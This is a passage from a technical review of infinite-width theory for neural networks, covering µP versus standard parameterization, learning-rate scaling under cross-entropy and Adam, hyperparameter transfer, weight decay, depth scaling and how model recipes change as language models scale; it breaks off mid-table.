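This makes it hard to extend the result to today's language models. Wikitext-103 contains only about 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions, and the models' widths have grown far less than their training data. Their early training may well follow the infinite-width limit, but the study gives no reason to think the finished models do. Vyas and colleagues say their results hold only when training time is fixed, and they make no claim about limits in which width and training time grow together.

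Repeating the data causes further differences. When Vyas and colleagues trained for many passes on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M, the training losses did not converge at any width they could try. The losses were all close to zero, so the differences between them were small in absolute terms but large relative to the losses. The networks did converge on new images.

They then took 50,000 images and gave half of them noisy labels. This time the networks differed in their test performance too. Some groups of narrower networks did better than groups of wider ones when the outputs within each group were averaged. So wider isn't always better under µP, at least for averaged networks that train repeatedly on data with many noisy labels.

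### Narrow networks differ by more than noise

A finite network could fall short of the infinite one for two reasons. First, a narrow network's predictions vary with its random initial weights. Second, all networks of that width share a systematic difference from the infinite network. Averaging the outputs of many networks with different initial weights removes the random variation but not the systematic difference. Vyas and colleagues use "variance" for the loss that averaging removes and "bias" for the remaining gap to the infinite network.

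In their experiments with little repetition of data, the bias of narrow networks was much larger than the variance. A single wide network did better than the average of many narrow ones, and the bias was larger on harder tasks. The Discretization Hypothesis that Simon and colleagues describe treats practical networks as noisy approximations to infinite ones, but most of these narrow networks' error was bias rather than noise.

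To see where the bias comes from, Vyas and colleagues studied small networks in the lazy regime, where the loss has an exact formula:

loss at time t = a₁ e^(−2λ₁t) + a₂ e^(−2λ₂t) + …

Here λₖ is the k-th eigenvalue of the kernel, and aₖ is the amount of the target that lies along its eigenvector. When the kernel was averaged over many initializations, its eigenvalues hardly changed with width. But in narrower networks, more of the target lay in directions with small eigenvalues, which the network learns slowly.

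A made-up example with two directions shows the effect. Suppose the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.1 at both widths, and the slow direction contains 10% of the target for a wide network and 20% for a narrow one. Both networks start with a loss of 1. By time 5 the fast part of the loss has almost vanished, and the total is about 0.037 for the wide network and twice that, 0.074, for the narrow one. Averaging several narrow networks would not help much, because they are all slow to learn the same part of the target.

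Vyas and colleagues found the same pattern in the kernels of ResNets after training on CIFAR-5M. The eigenvalues were nearly the same at all widths, but the kernels of wider networks were somewhat better aligned with the task. This is only indirect evidence about how the bias arose, because these networks learned features and their kernels changed during training.

### What the weights of trained models look like

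Agreement between finite networks shows that they are converging, but doesn't identify the limit. A more direct test is to derive a property of the infinite-width limit and look for it in trained networks. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) does this with the singular values of the hidden weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions.

The singular values of a large random matrix fill a continuous range, called the bulk, whose shape is known exactly. Each training step adds one term to the matrix for each example, and each term stretches only a single direction. If the number of steps and the batch size stay fixed while the width goes to infinity, there are too few terms to alter the bulk. The µP limit therefore predicts an unchanged bulk plus a few outliers, which are large singular values that have separated from the bulk.

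The results depended on the task:

| Task | Possible outputs | Width | Singular values after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 10 | 256 to 2,048 | Bulk unchanged, a few outliers |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 256 | Bulk changed shape |
| Predicting the next word in C4 | About 50,000 | 192 to 1,536 | Bulk changed shape |

The CIFAR-10 networks still fit the prediction after thousands of steps, and the outliers grew in much the same way at width 256 as at 2,048. But the ImageNet network and the language models, which trained on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), do not fit it.

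*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* suggests that the number of outputs explains the difference. In practice, training adds far more terms than the network has neurons, so the bulk stays intact only if most of the terms point in the same few directions. The gradient that reaches the last hidden layer is a combination of the output weights for the classes. With 10 classes, it can point in at most 10 independent directions at any one time, whereas with 50,000 possible next words and a width of 768, it can point in any direction. But the tasks also differ in difficulty and length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of outputs.

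This is consistent with what Vyas and colleagues found for transformers, because networks of different widths can have similar losses, logits and attention matrices without having the weights that the limit predicts for a fixed number of outputs. Such networks may be approaching a different limit, in which the number of outputs grows with the width. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* analyzes this limit for linear networks and finds that training changes the shape of the bulk, but its upper edge still settles once the network is wide enough. The calculation covers only a single step of gradient descent.

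## Which scaling rule do practitioners follow, and where does it lead?

Most developers of large models use SP with a single learning rate, which they retune at each new size. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, call this the dominant practice and give the open OLMo 2 language models as an example. Without retuning, a wider model can train much worse. Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained SP transformers at several widths, trying learning rates spaced a factor of four apart. The best rate at width 128 was 1/64. At width 2,048, that rate gave a loss of 7.25 on held-out text, while 1/1,024 gave 2.74.

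Wide SP networks train stably and learn features, although the theory so far implies that no learning rate should work well for them. According to that theory, the logits blow up unless the learning rate falls like 1/n, and at that rate the features stop changing. Haas and colleagues report that the best learning rates for these networks often fall roughly like 1/√n. When a network gets 16 times wider, its best learning rate is therefore often only about 4 times smaller, rather than 16 times smaller.

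### Why growing logits need not stop training

Haas and colleagues trace the puzzle to the loss function. The instability result assumes squared loss, but most classifiers and language models train with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. The logits affect a gradient step on the weights through the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit:

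squared loss: logit − target

cross-entropy loss: probability − (1 for the correct answer, 0 for any other)

The squared-loss derivative grows with the logit. The cross-entropy derivative always lies between −1 and 1, however large the logits become.

The network with two hidden layers from the earlier blow-up calculation shows the difference. If we train only the middle matrix W, a step with learning rate ε changes the logit by εne, where e is the negative of the derivative above. It changes each feature kᵢ by εneVᵢ, where the output weight Vᵢ is typically about 1/√n in size. With ε = 0.1/√n, the logit changes by 0.1√n × e, which is e at width 100 and 4e at width 1,600. For squared loss, the target is 1. For cross-entropy, there are two classes, and the logit determines the probability of the correct one. Starting from a logit of zero, training goes as follows.

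| Steps taken | Squared loss, n = 100 | Squared loss, n = 1,600 | Cross-entropy, n = 100 | Cross-entropy, n = 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −8 | 0.88 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 1.17 | 2.79 |

Making the network 16 times wider makes the first change in the logit 4 times larger under either loss. Under squared loss, the overshoot becomes the next error, and the error triples at every step. Under cross-entropy, the larger logit only makes the network more confident, with a probability of 0.88 for the correct class instead of 0.62, so the next step is smaller relative to the first. Because the error e cannot exceed 1 in size under cross-entropy, no step can change a typical feature by more than about 0.1 at any width.

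### Three ranges of learning rate

Haas and colleagues write the learning rate as η/nᵅ and prove that, under cross-entropy loss, there are three ranges.

| Learning rate | Logits | Change in hidden features | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η/n or smaller (α ≥ 1) | Bounded | Shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n | Stable | Stable |
| From η/√n to just above η/n (½ ≤ α < 1) | Grow like n to the power 1 − α | Proportional to n to the power ½ − α | Stable | Blows up |
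| Larger than η/√n (α < ½) | Unbounded | Unbounded | Blows up | Blows up |

The middle range is called "controlled divergence". At α = ½, a 16-fold increase in width makes the logits 4 times larger and leaves the size of the feature changes the same. At α = ¾, the same increase in width doubles the logits and halves the feature changes.

The upper edge lies at 1/√n because one step at this rate changes the output weights by about 1/√n each, which is also their initial size, so the gradients they pass back to earlier layers stay about as large as before. At a higher rate, the output weights would outgrow their initial size and enlarge those gradients, which would enlarge the features and, on the next step, the output weights again. A network with one hidden layer has no matrix between hidden layers, and it tolerates a learning rate that doesn't fall with width.

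The proof covers fully connected networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by plain gradient descent for a fixed number of steps. Haas and colleagues also found that the catapult effect could not explain the high learning rates, because in a simple linear network under SP and squared loss, the instability gets worse from the first steps unless the learning rate falls like 1/n.

### How well experiments fit

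The tests of these predictions used fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and GPT-style transformers with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With plain gradient descent and cross-entropy loss, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√n as the width n grew, both for deep fully connected networks on images and for transformers on text. In the fully connected networks trained with squared loss, it fell roughly as 1/n. The theory predicts only the largest stable learning rate, but the best rate was usually close to it.

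If squared loss does badly under SP because it forces the learning rate down, the two losses should perform more alike under µP, where both allow the same learning-rate scaling. In eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the gap in the best training accuracy was much smaller under µP.

The results are less consistent for Adam. With Adam, hidden layers need a learning rate of about 1/n whatever the loss, and deep fully connected networks followed this rule. The GPT models were closer to 1/√n when their normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard size, had trainable scale factors. When Haas and colleagues removed these factors, the scaling moved toward 1/n. They suggest that the scale factors favor a higher rate because they stabilize training and learn too slowly at 1/n. The theorem doesn't cover this mechanism. In Lingle's SP transformers,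 which also used Adam and trainable scale factors, the best rate fell fourfold with each fourfold increase in width. That looks more like 1/n, although the tested rates were a factor of four apart, which allows only a rough estimate.

### A path that the dichotomy does not cover

Yang and Hu's dichotomy covers only rules that keep the logits bounded. SP with a learning rate of η/√n does not keep them bounded, so it leads to neither of the dichotomy's two limits. The hidden layers keep learning features, as they do under µP, but changes in the first layer shrink like 1/n. Neither the logits nor the NTK has a finite limit. The predicted probabilities remain well defined, but after a single step they approach 0 and 1 for an example the network has just trained on.

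In the training loss, logit growth with width looks like rapid progress toward the lowest possible value, but it is little evidence about expected loss on new data. The cross-entropy loss on a wrong answer is roughly the gap between the wrong logit and the right one, so if logits on new inputs also grow with width, mistakes add more to the loss. Haas and colleagues leave the effect on generalization open and suggest that logit growth may partly explain why SP networks are often overconfident.

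### Do updates stay aligned with activations?

An earlier explanation of the puzzle is that weight changes may not stay aligned with the activations they multiply, contrary to what was assumed. If the alignment weakens during training, the sum of their products grows more like √n than n, where n is the network's width, and the network can train at a learning rate √n times higher.

In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), Everett, Xiao and colleagues investigated this with tens of thousands of transformers, up to a width of 16,384 and 26.8 billion parameters, using four parameterizations and three types of optimizer. They measured alignment on a scale where 0.5 means the terms cancel as random terms would and 1 means they fully add up. Alignment started at 0.5 and varied widely during training. In the output layer, it briefly rose above 0.9 under µP but peaked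 between 0.7 and 0.8 under SP. In the fully connected hidden layers, it never exceeded 0.8.

The most important alignment here is between the *initial* output weights and the changes in the features. In Yang and Hu's theory these line up, which is why SP cannot both learn features and keep its logits bounded. Everett and colleagues assumed that they do not line up, in which case SP can learn features if each type of layer has its own learning rate. Under Adam, that rate stays constant for the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and falls as 1/n for the hidden and output layers.

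This rule worked very well. The table gives the loss on held-out text for the 26.8-billion-parameter models trained with Adam. For the last column, Everett and colleagues also tuned a constant multiplier for each type of layer at width 1,024 and reused it at every other width.

| | One learning rate | Rate per layer type | Rate per layer type, tuned constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
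| NTP | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| µP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.630 | 2.633 |

SP did best, and an SP model with 15.3 billion parameters even beat the largest µP model. Tuning the constants cut µP's deficit from 0.070 to 0.027, so part of the gap came from constants that suited SP better. All these models trained for 50,000 steps on about 6.6 billion tokens, which is little text for networks of this size, and the ranking might change in longer runs.

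Haas and colleagues dispute the alignment hypothesis. Everett and colleagues measured the alignment of the whole weight matrix, but its random initial part is much larger than its learned part and can hide how the learned part behaves. When Haas and colleagues measured the two parts separately in transformers, alignment declined during training, but by a similar amount at every width. After about 2,000 batches, alignment still depended far too weakly on width to explain a factor of √n.

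If they are right, the logits must eventually grow with width under Everett and colleagues' rule too. Haas and colleagues observed this growth on CIFAR-10. They also found that the rule's best learning rate fell as width increased on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset. So a rule that works very well on text can fail on images, and the reason may be the number of possible outputs, as the end of this section explains.

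### Tuning a small model for a large one

µP is attractive in practice because it allows hyperparameter transfer. Developers can't afford to train a large model repeatedly with different settings, so *Tensor Programs V* proposed tuning a small µP network and reusing its settings, rescaled by the µP rules, for the large one. In Lingle's version for transformers trained with Adam, the small model has width 128. If its best learning rate is 1/64, a model of width 8,192 keeps 1/64 for its embedding layer and uses 1/4,096 for its hidden and output matrices.

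*Tensor Programs V* used the method for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, which outperformed baseline models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion. Everett and colleagues object that the µP model had layer-specific learning rates and tuned constants, while the SP baseline had neither. Lingle points out that the µP model also trained at higher numerical precision. The experiment did not test whether the transferred settings were still the best at the larger size.

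Lingle checked this for the learning rate, in models from 2 million to 10 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Width | Loss at 1/256 | Loss at 1/64 | Loss at 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | 3.766 | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | 2.983 | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | 2.459 | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | 2.167 | 2.169 |

The best base rate was 1/64 at every size, though in the largest model 1/16 did almost as well. A finer sweep showed a slight drift in the best rate. In smaller experiments, transfer failed when the normalization layers had trainable scale factors. The usual form of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, could also prevent transfer. Common components of real models can therefore break the transfer expected from the theory.

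### What developers have disclosed

Several developers have said that they use µP or something close to it. An early example was Cerebras-GPT, a 2023 family of open language models with up to 13 billion parameters, though Lingle notes that it used µP only for models of up to 2.7 billion. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) list MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 (2025) and Cohere's Command A (2025) among the openly described models that used variants of µP.

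The evidence for other commercial models is indirect. Kosson and colleagues mention that Meta's Llama 4 used an internal technique called MetaP, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest it used µP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI may have cited the paper without training GPT-4 with µP, and MetaP may not have the same limit as µP despite the similar name.

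Other practitioners rely more on measurement. The developers of DeepSeek LLM, for example, fitted formulas that predict the best learning rate and batch size from the amount of computation. These formulas also define a sequence of models, but no theorem shows that it converges to a limit.

Research on µP has continued in 2026. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived its scaling for grouped-query attention, in which groups of components share some of their weights. Their team includes researchers from Cerebras, a chip company, and MBZUAI IFM, an institute in Abu Dhabi. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) covers models that combine transformers with state-space layers, an alternative way of processing sequences.

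### A proof for linear networks

Until recently, no one had proved that the best learning rate converges as a deep µP network widens. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) proves this for linear networks of any depth, trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. The proof assumes that the first and last layers are frozen and that the dataset and number of steps are fixed. The best learning rate here is the one that gives the lowest training loss after that number of steps.

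The one-step case is easy to follow. Take one training example with target y, scaled so that the squares of its inputs average one, and let L be the number of trained matrices. After one step the output is a polynomial in the learning rate:

f = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L

Under µP, as width grows, the initial output f₀ and all coefficients above φ₁ go to zero, while φ₁ approaches Ly. The output therefore approaches ηLy, which equals the target y when η = 1/L. With three trained matrices, the best learning rate approaches 1/3.

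After two or more steps, the higher powers no longer vanish, but the coefficients still converge to fixed numbers. Hayou proves that the best learning rate converges to a positive constant, provided the limiting loss has a single minimum. Under SP, the best rate for the first step goes to zero. The learning rate also transferred in experiments with ReLU networks and Adam, which the proof does not cover.

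Hayou adds, without proof, that under NTP the best learning rate grows without bound. The one-example case contradicts this, because one step under NTP changes the output by ηL(y − f₀) in the limit, so the best rate is again 1/L. A network that approaches a kernel limit can therefore also have a stable best learning rate. Everett and colleagues found that all four parameterizations could transfer learning rates once each layer type had its own rate, although the mean-field one showed some drift. So learning-rate transfer alone doesn't show which limit a network is approaching.

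Learning rate transfer also doesn't show that µP's limit is a good one. Hayou writes that Yang and Hu explained transfer by the idea that this limit is optimal, meaning that no other parameterization's limit reaches a lower training loss. Hayou's proof of transfer doesn't assume this and requires only that the loss, as a function of the learning rate, converges as width grows.

### Weight decay changes the rule during training

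Practitioners train most language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Kosson and colleagues argue that for most of a training run, weight decay rather than µP keeps feature learning similar across widths.

The argument concerns the relative update, which is the size of a weight change divided by the size of the weights. Adam's updates have a size of about ηs, where η is the learning rate and s depends only on the shape of the matrix. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each adds η²s² to the squared size of the weights, |W|², while weight decay with coefficient λ removes about 2ηλ|W|². The two balance when |W|² = ηs²/(2λ), so late in training the relative update is √(2ηλ), which depends only on the product of η and λ.

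When a network becomes 16 times wider, µP divides the learning rate η of its hidden layers by 16. Under standard weight decay, the coefficient λ stays the same. The "independent" form multiplies λ by 16 to keep the product ηλ constant. The table compares the relative update in the wide network with that in the narrow one.

| Rule for a network 16 times wider | At the start | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
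| Same η, same λ | 4 times larger | The same |
| µP with standard decay | 4 times smaller | 4 times smaller |
| µP with independent decay | 4 times smaller | The same |

In µP theory, the wide network's updates should be 4 times smaller throughout training, but in practice learning rates transfer much better with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues found that µP's alignment assumptions held only very early in the training of LLaMA-style language models. After that, a given relative change in the weights produced about the same relative change in a layer's output at every width, so the wide network no longer needed smaller updates.

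They attribute this partly to large batches. When a layer trains on one example, the weight change lines up perfectly with that example's activations. With a batch, each example is also affected by the changes made for all the others. If these changes are unrelated, their combined effect exceeds that of the example's own change by a factor of about √(B/n), where B is the number of tokens in the batch and n is the width. With their batches of about a million tokens and a width of 2,048, this factor is about 23. Its dependence on n cancels the scaling that µP assumes. The infinite-width limit with a fixed batch size avoids this problem, because n eventually exceeds B.

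This finding and Haas and colleagues' finding that alignment hardly depends on width can both be correct, because the two groups measured alignment differently. Haas and colleagues compared the effect of an update with the largest effect a matrix of the same spectral norm could have. Kosson and colleagues compared it with the size of the update's entries, which Adam's learning rate controls. An update that spreads over many directions can have large entries and a small spectral norm. Weakening alignment in Kosson and colleagues' sense may still help explain why transformers trained with Adam tolerate high learning rates.

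In the table, µP with independent decay differs from no scaling only at the start of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP acts mainly as a warmup, an initial period of reduced learning rates. To test this, they dropped µP's scaling and added an explicit warmup that starts at 1/16 of the normal rate and rises exponentially. This restored most of the transfer, although µP remained slightly more stable at high learning rates. Lengthening the usual linear warmup did not work as well.

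*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also describes µP's transfer as effective mainly early in training and notes that longer runs need adjusted weight decay. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings do not transfer without adjustment when the number of training tokens changes.

### The embedding layer

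In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) offer a different account of µP's advantage. Under AdamW, their versions of SP and µP differ in the embedding layer's learning rate, the normalization layers' learning rate, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They trained transformers with every combination of these four settings, at widths from 128 to 2,048.

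The embedding learning rate accounted for most of the difference between SP and µP. The version of SP tested scales every learning rate like 1/n, where n is the width, which suits the hidden layers. The embedding layer doesn't sum over neurons, so its rate doesn't need to shrink with width. Scaling it like 1/n makes the layer learn 16 times more slowly at width 2,048 than at width 128. Slow embeddings also made training unstable near the best learning rate. Keeping SP's embedding rate constant removed the instability and matched µP's transfer across widths, while slowing down the embeddings in µP brought the instability back.

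In these experiments, transfer was sometimes reliable without weight decay, and adding weight decay did not fix the least stable combinations. It made losses easier to predict across widths but raised the loss when the number of steps was fixed. Kosson and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general explanation, though it may hold for the longer runs they studied. Kalra and Barkeshli ran each setting only once, on a single dataset, in models of up to about a billion parameters.

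Their improved version of SP scales the embedding, hidden and output layers in the way that Everett and colleagues recommend, and Kosson and colleagues use a similar rule in place of full µP. It keeps SP's larger initial output weights, and Haas and colleagues place it, like SP with a rate of η/√n, at the edge of controlled divergence. Whether the logits visibly grow depends on how the width n compares with the number of possible outputs d. Random output weights of SP's size can magnify a typical change in the features by at most a factor of about

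1 + √(n/d)

This bound rises from about 6 at width 256 to 21 at width 4,096 with 10 image classes, but only from 1.07 to 1.29 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. At these widths, a language model's logits therefore give little indication of whether it follows this rule or µP, even though the two lead to different limits if the width keeps growing while the vocabulary stays fixed.

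## What else grows when models are scaled up?

The width theorems apply when the training data, batch size and number of steps stay fixed as the network gets wider. Developers usually train larger models on more text for more steps, and often make them deeper. What the models approach then depends on the scaling path, meaning how all these quantities change together.

### Width grows slowest

A transformer layer of width n has about 12n² weights, because its matrices connect n neurons to n or 4n others. Doubling the width at fixed depth therefore roughly quadruples the number of parameters.

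In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a larger model and more data. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is often called the Chinchilla rule, after the model the team trained with it. The table applies the rule to the 24-layer transformer, with batches of 500,000 tokens and the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

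| Width | Parameters | Training tokens | Steps | Operations | Tokens per unit of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.3 billion | 6 billion | 12,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 6 million |
| 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 24 billion | 48,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 12 million |
| 4,096 | 4.8 billion | 97 billion | 193,000 | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 24 million |

Doubling the width quadruples the data and multiplies the computation by 16. So with 10,000 times the computation, the data grow 100-fold but the width only tenfold. A developer can keep the number of steps constant by quadrupling the batch size, but the theorems hold the batch size constant too. If depth doubles along with width, parameters and data grow eightfold and computation grows 64-fold.

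The Chinchilla rule minimizes the loss for a given amount of training computation and ignores the computation needed to run the finished model. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, write that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" relative to the rule, to save computation during deployment and reinforcement learning (a later training stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks). The rule's ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, so 100 times that would be 2,000 tokens per parameter. In practice, the data can therefore be even larger relative to the width than in the table.

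In an online discussion of the NTK, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted the kernel picture partly because the number of data points seems to be large relative to the width in practice, and because taking many gradient steps is valuable even from a careful initialization. Analyses of real networks therefore have to deal with long optimization paths. He still thought alignment methods should at least work in the kernel regime, where in some sense everything is present from the start and training only perturbs it.

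The path can matter a great deal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that finite width n shifts a network's output by T/n after T steps. If T stays at 1,000, the shift vanishes as n grows. If T grows like n², as in the table, the shift grows like n, and we can't use the infinite-width limit at fixed T to predict where the sequence goes.

### When data grow in proportion to width

Even an NTP network can adapt its kernel if the task grows with the network. One example is a one-hidden-layer linear network with d inputs and preactivations hᵢ = uᵢ·x/√d. As before, the weights start with variance one, the output multiplier is 1/√n, and pairs of opposite neurons make the initial output zero. The target is y = β·x/√d, where β has d coefficients of typical size one. Learning all of them takes a number of examples proportional to d.

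If only the hidden weights train, and there are enough examples, they fit the target with the change

change in uᵢ = vᵢβ/√n

Each preactivation then changes by vᵢy/√n, which vanishes as n grows, so no single neuron moves much. But now measure how strongly the whole layer responds to the direction that matters, by averaging (uᵢ·b)² over neurons, where b is β scaled to length one. This average starts at 1. Since β has length of about √d, training raises the average to

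1 + d/n

The average response is 1.01 with n = 10,000 neurons and d = 100 inputs, and 2 with 10,000 of each. If d stays fixed while n goes to infinity, the response approaches 1, as the kernel limit requires. If d and n stay equal as they grow, the response is 2 at every width. This average is part of the NTK component for the output weights, so a change in it means the kernel has adapted to the task. Each kernel value changes by only about 1/n, but the changes line up with the targets across all examples.

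*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* solves the training of deep linear networks in a limit of this kind, where width, input dimension and the number of examples go to infinity in fixed ratios. Under NTP, the growth of the kernel's largest eigenvalue depends strongly on the ratio of width to input dimension, and the network becomes lazy only as that ratio gets large. Under µP, the growth is almost the same at every ratio. The largest stable learning rate depends on this eigenvalue, so under µP it is also nearly the same at every ratio, even when networks of different widths reach different losses.

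That last possibility is missing from the fixed-data limit. An infinitely wide network can fit a finite dataset perfectly and has nothing to gain from extra width. Real language models are different, because a smaller model does worse when it is too small for its data. This explains the earlier warning from *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* that the fixed-data limit is "overly optimistic". *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning* (Ringel, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the Gaussian-process limit as one that networks rarely reach in practice, but a useful starting point for more realistic theories.

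The proportional limit is closer to practice, but it still differs from the path in the table because its data grow like n, while the Chinchilla rule makes data grow like n². For a linear function of d inputs, growing the data in proportion to n keeps the number of examples per coefficient constant, because d also grows like n. A nonlinear network can use all n² of its weights, so with the same data growth it has fewer and fewer examples relative to what it could learn. The exact solution doesn't cover nonlinear networks.

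### Depth needs its own rule

Most deep networks are residual: each layer adds something to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. With L layers, and leaving out the constants that depend on width,

next h = h + b × Wφ(h)

where b is a fixed multiplier on the added part, called the residual branch. µP doesn't determine how b should change with depth. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, found that the best learning rate for µP networks on CIFAR-10 stayed the same as the width changed but not as the depth changed. Setting b = 1/√L made it transfer across both.

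Without this factor, h grows exponentially with depth in the linear case. At initialization, Wh is about as large as h and points in an unrelated direction, so with b = 1 every layer doubles the squared size of h. The squared size grows 1,024-fold after 10 layers and about 10³⁰-fold after 100. With b = 1/√L, each layer multiplies the squared size by only 1 + 1/L. It grows 2.59-fold over 10 layers and 2.70-fold over 100, approaching e, about 2.72, as L increases.

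The same factor also controls how much the features change during training. Like the width multipliers, it enters each weight change twice, so each layer changes the final features by about 1/L. Because these changes point in similar directions, the L layers together produce a change that does not depend on depth. This is the earlier coin-flip argument about neurons, applied to layers.

Bordelon and colleagues derive a joint limit of infinite width and depth in which the features keep changing during training. They also tested how finite convolutional networks approach this limit, using the average output of networks with width 512 and depth 128 as a stand-in for it. Adding layers to narrow networks barely brought them closer to the stand-in, because width was the bottleneck. In wide networks, the distance shrank roughly in inverse proportion to depth. The comparison covers only 250 training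 steps, far fewer than training a language model takes.

Normalization layers, which most practical networks have, partly restored transfer across depth without the new factor, but less consistently than the factor did. In vision transformers, the gains from extra depth leveled off with the usual design but continued further with b = 1/√L. So the choice of b affects both how easy deeper models are to tune and whether adding depth keeps improving them.

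How fast depth grows relative to width can also matter. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* studies predictive coding, a training method that uses only information available to neighboring neurons. In linear residual networks, predictive coding's gradients differ from ordinary gradients by a relative error proportional to L/n, the ratio of depth to width. This error vanishes if width grows faster than depth. If both grow at the same rate, there is no reason to expect the error to shrink, however wide the networks get.

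### Successive models follow different recipes

Along all these paths, only sizes change. But developers also change the architecture, the optimizer, the data and the later stages of training from one generation of models to the next.

Patel and Han measured the effects of better data and better model recipes in small language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from 9 billion tokens of web pages to far larger, carefully filtered ones. They trained models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because the training texts differed and the models couldn't be ranked by their loss on a fixed text. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised scores as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better model recipes as much as a 3.7-fold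 increase.

These ratios may not hold for large models. Patel and Han think that newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible, which a small experiment can't detect. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little or even hurt in small models but become valuable in large ones. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who picks the best recipe at each size will then switch recipes as its models grow.

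Two recipes can also reach the same loss with very different amounts of computation. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports four models trained with one recipe, each with ten times the computation of the last. Their losses on unseen code were 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was trained with a different recipe, also scored 0.202, but Magic's scaling curve reaches that loss with 1/48 of the computation. Someone who knew only how much computation each used would expect DeepSeek's model to do much better.

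Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A reply in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" means the very largest models may have used more. But if some frontier models stayed below that figure, size alone can't explain why they were better than their predecessors.

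OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

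Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under such a law, multiplying the computation by a constant factor removes a constant fraction of the loss above some floor. If that fraction is a tenth and the loss starts 1.0 above the floor, successive multiplications reduce it by 0.10, then 0.09, then 0.081. For the yearly drop to become seven times larger, either the computation has to increase enormously or the law has to change.

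gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its spring 2026 model combined two years of accumulated research with computing power that had been available but unused. On this account, the acceleration came partly from a backlog and may not continue. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. Whether or not gw is right, the models before and after the acceleration differ in more than size.

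Pretraining loss also doesn't capture a large part of what changed because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist observes that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. One possible reason is that the companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning at different times.

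### Fitting one curve to several recipes

Suppose that recipe A reaches a loss of 2 + c^(−0.3) with c units of computation, and a later recipe B reaches 1.8 + c^(−0.3). As c grows, the loss approaches 2 under A and 1.8 under B. A company trains its first two models with A and its third with B.

| Computation c | Recipe A throughout | Switch to B for the third model |
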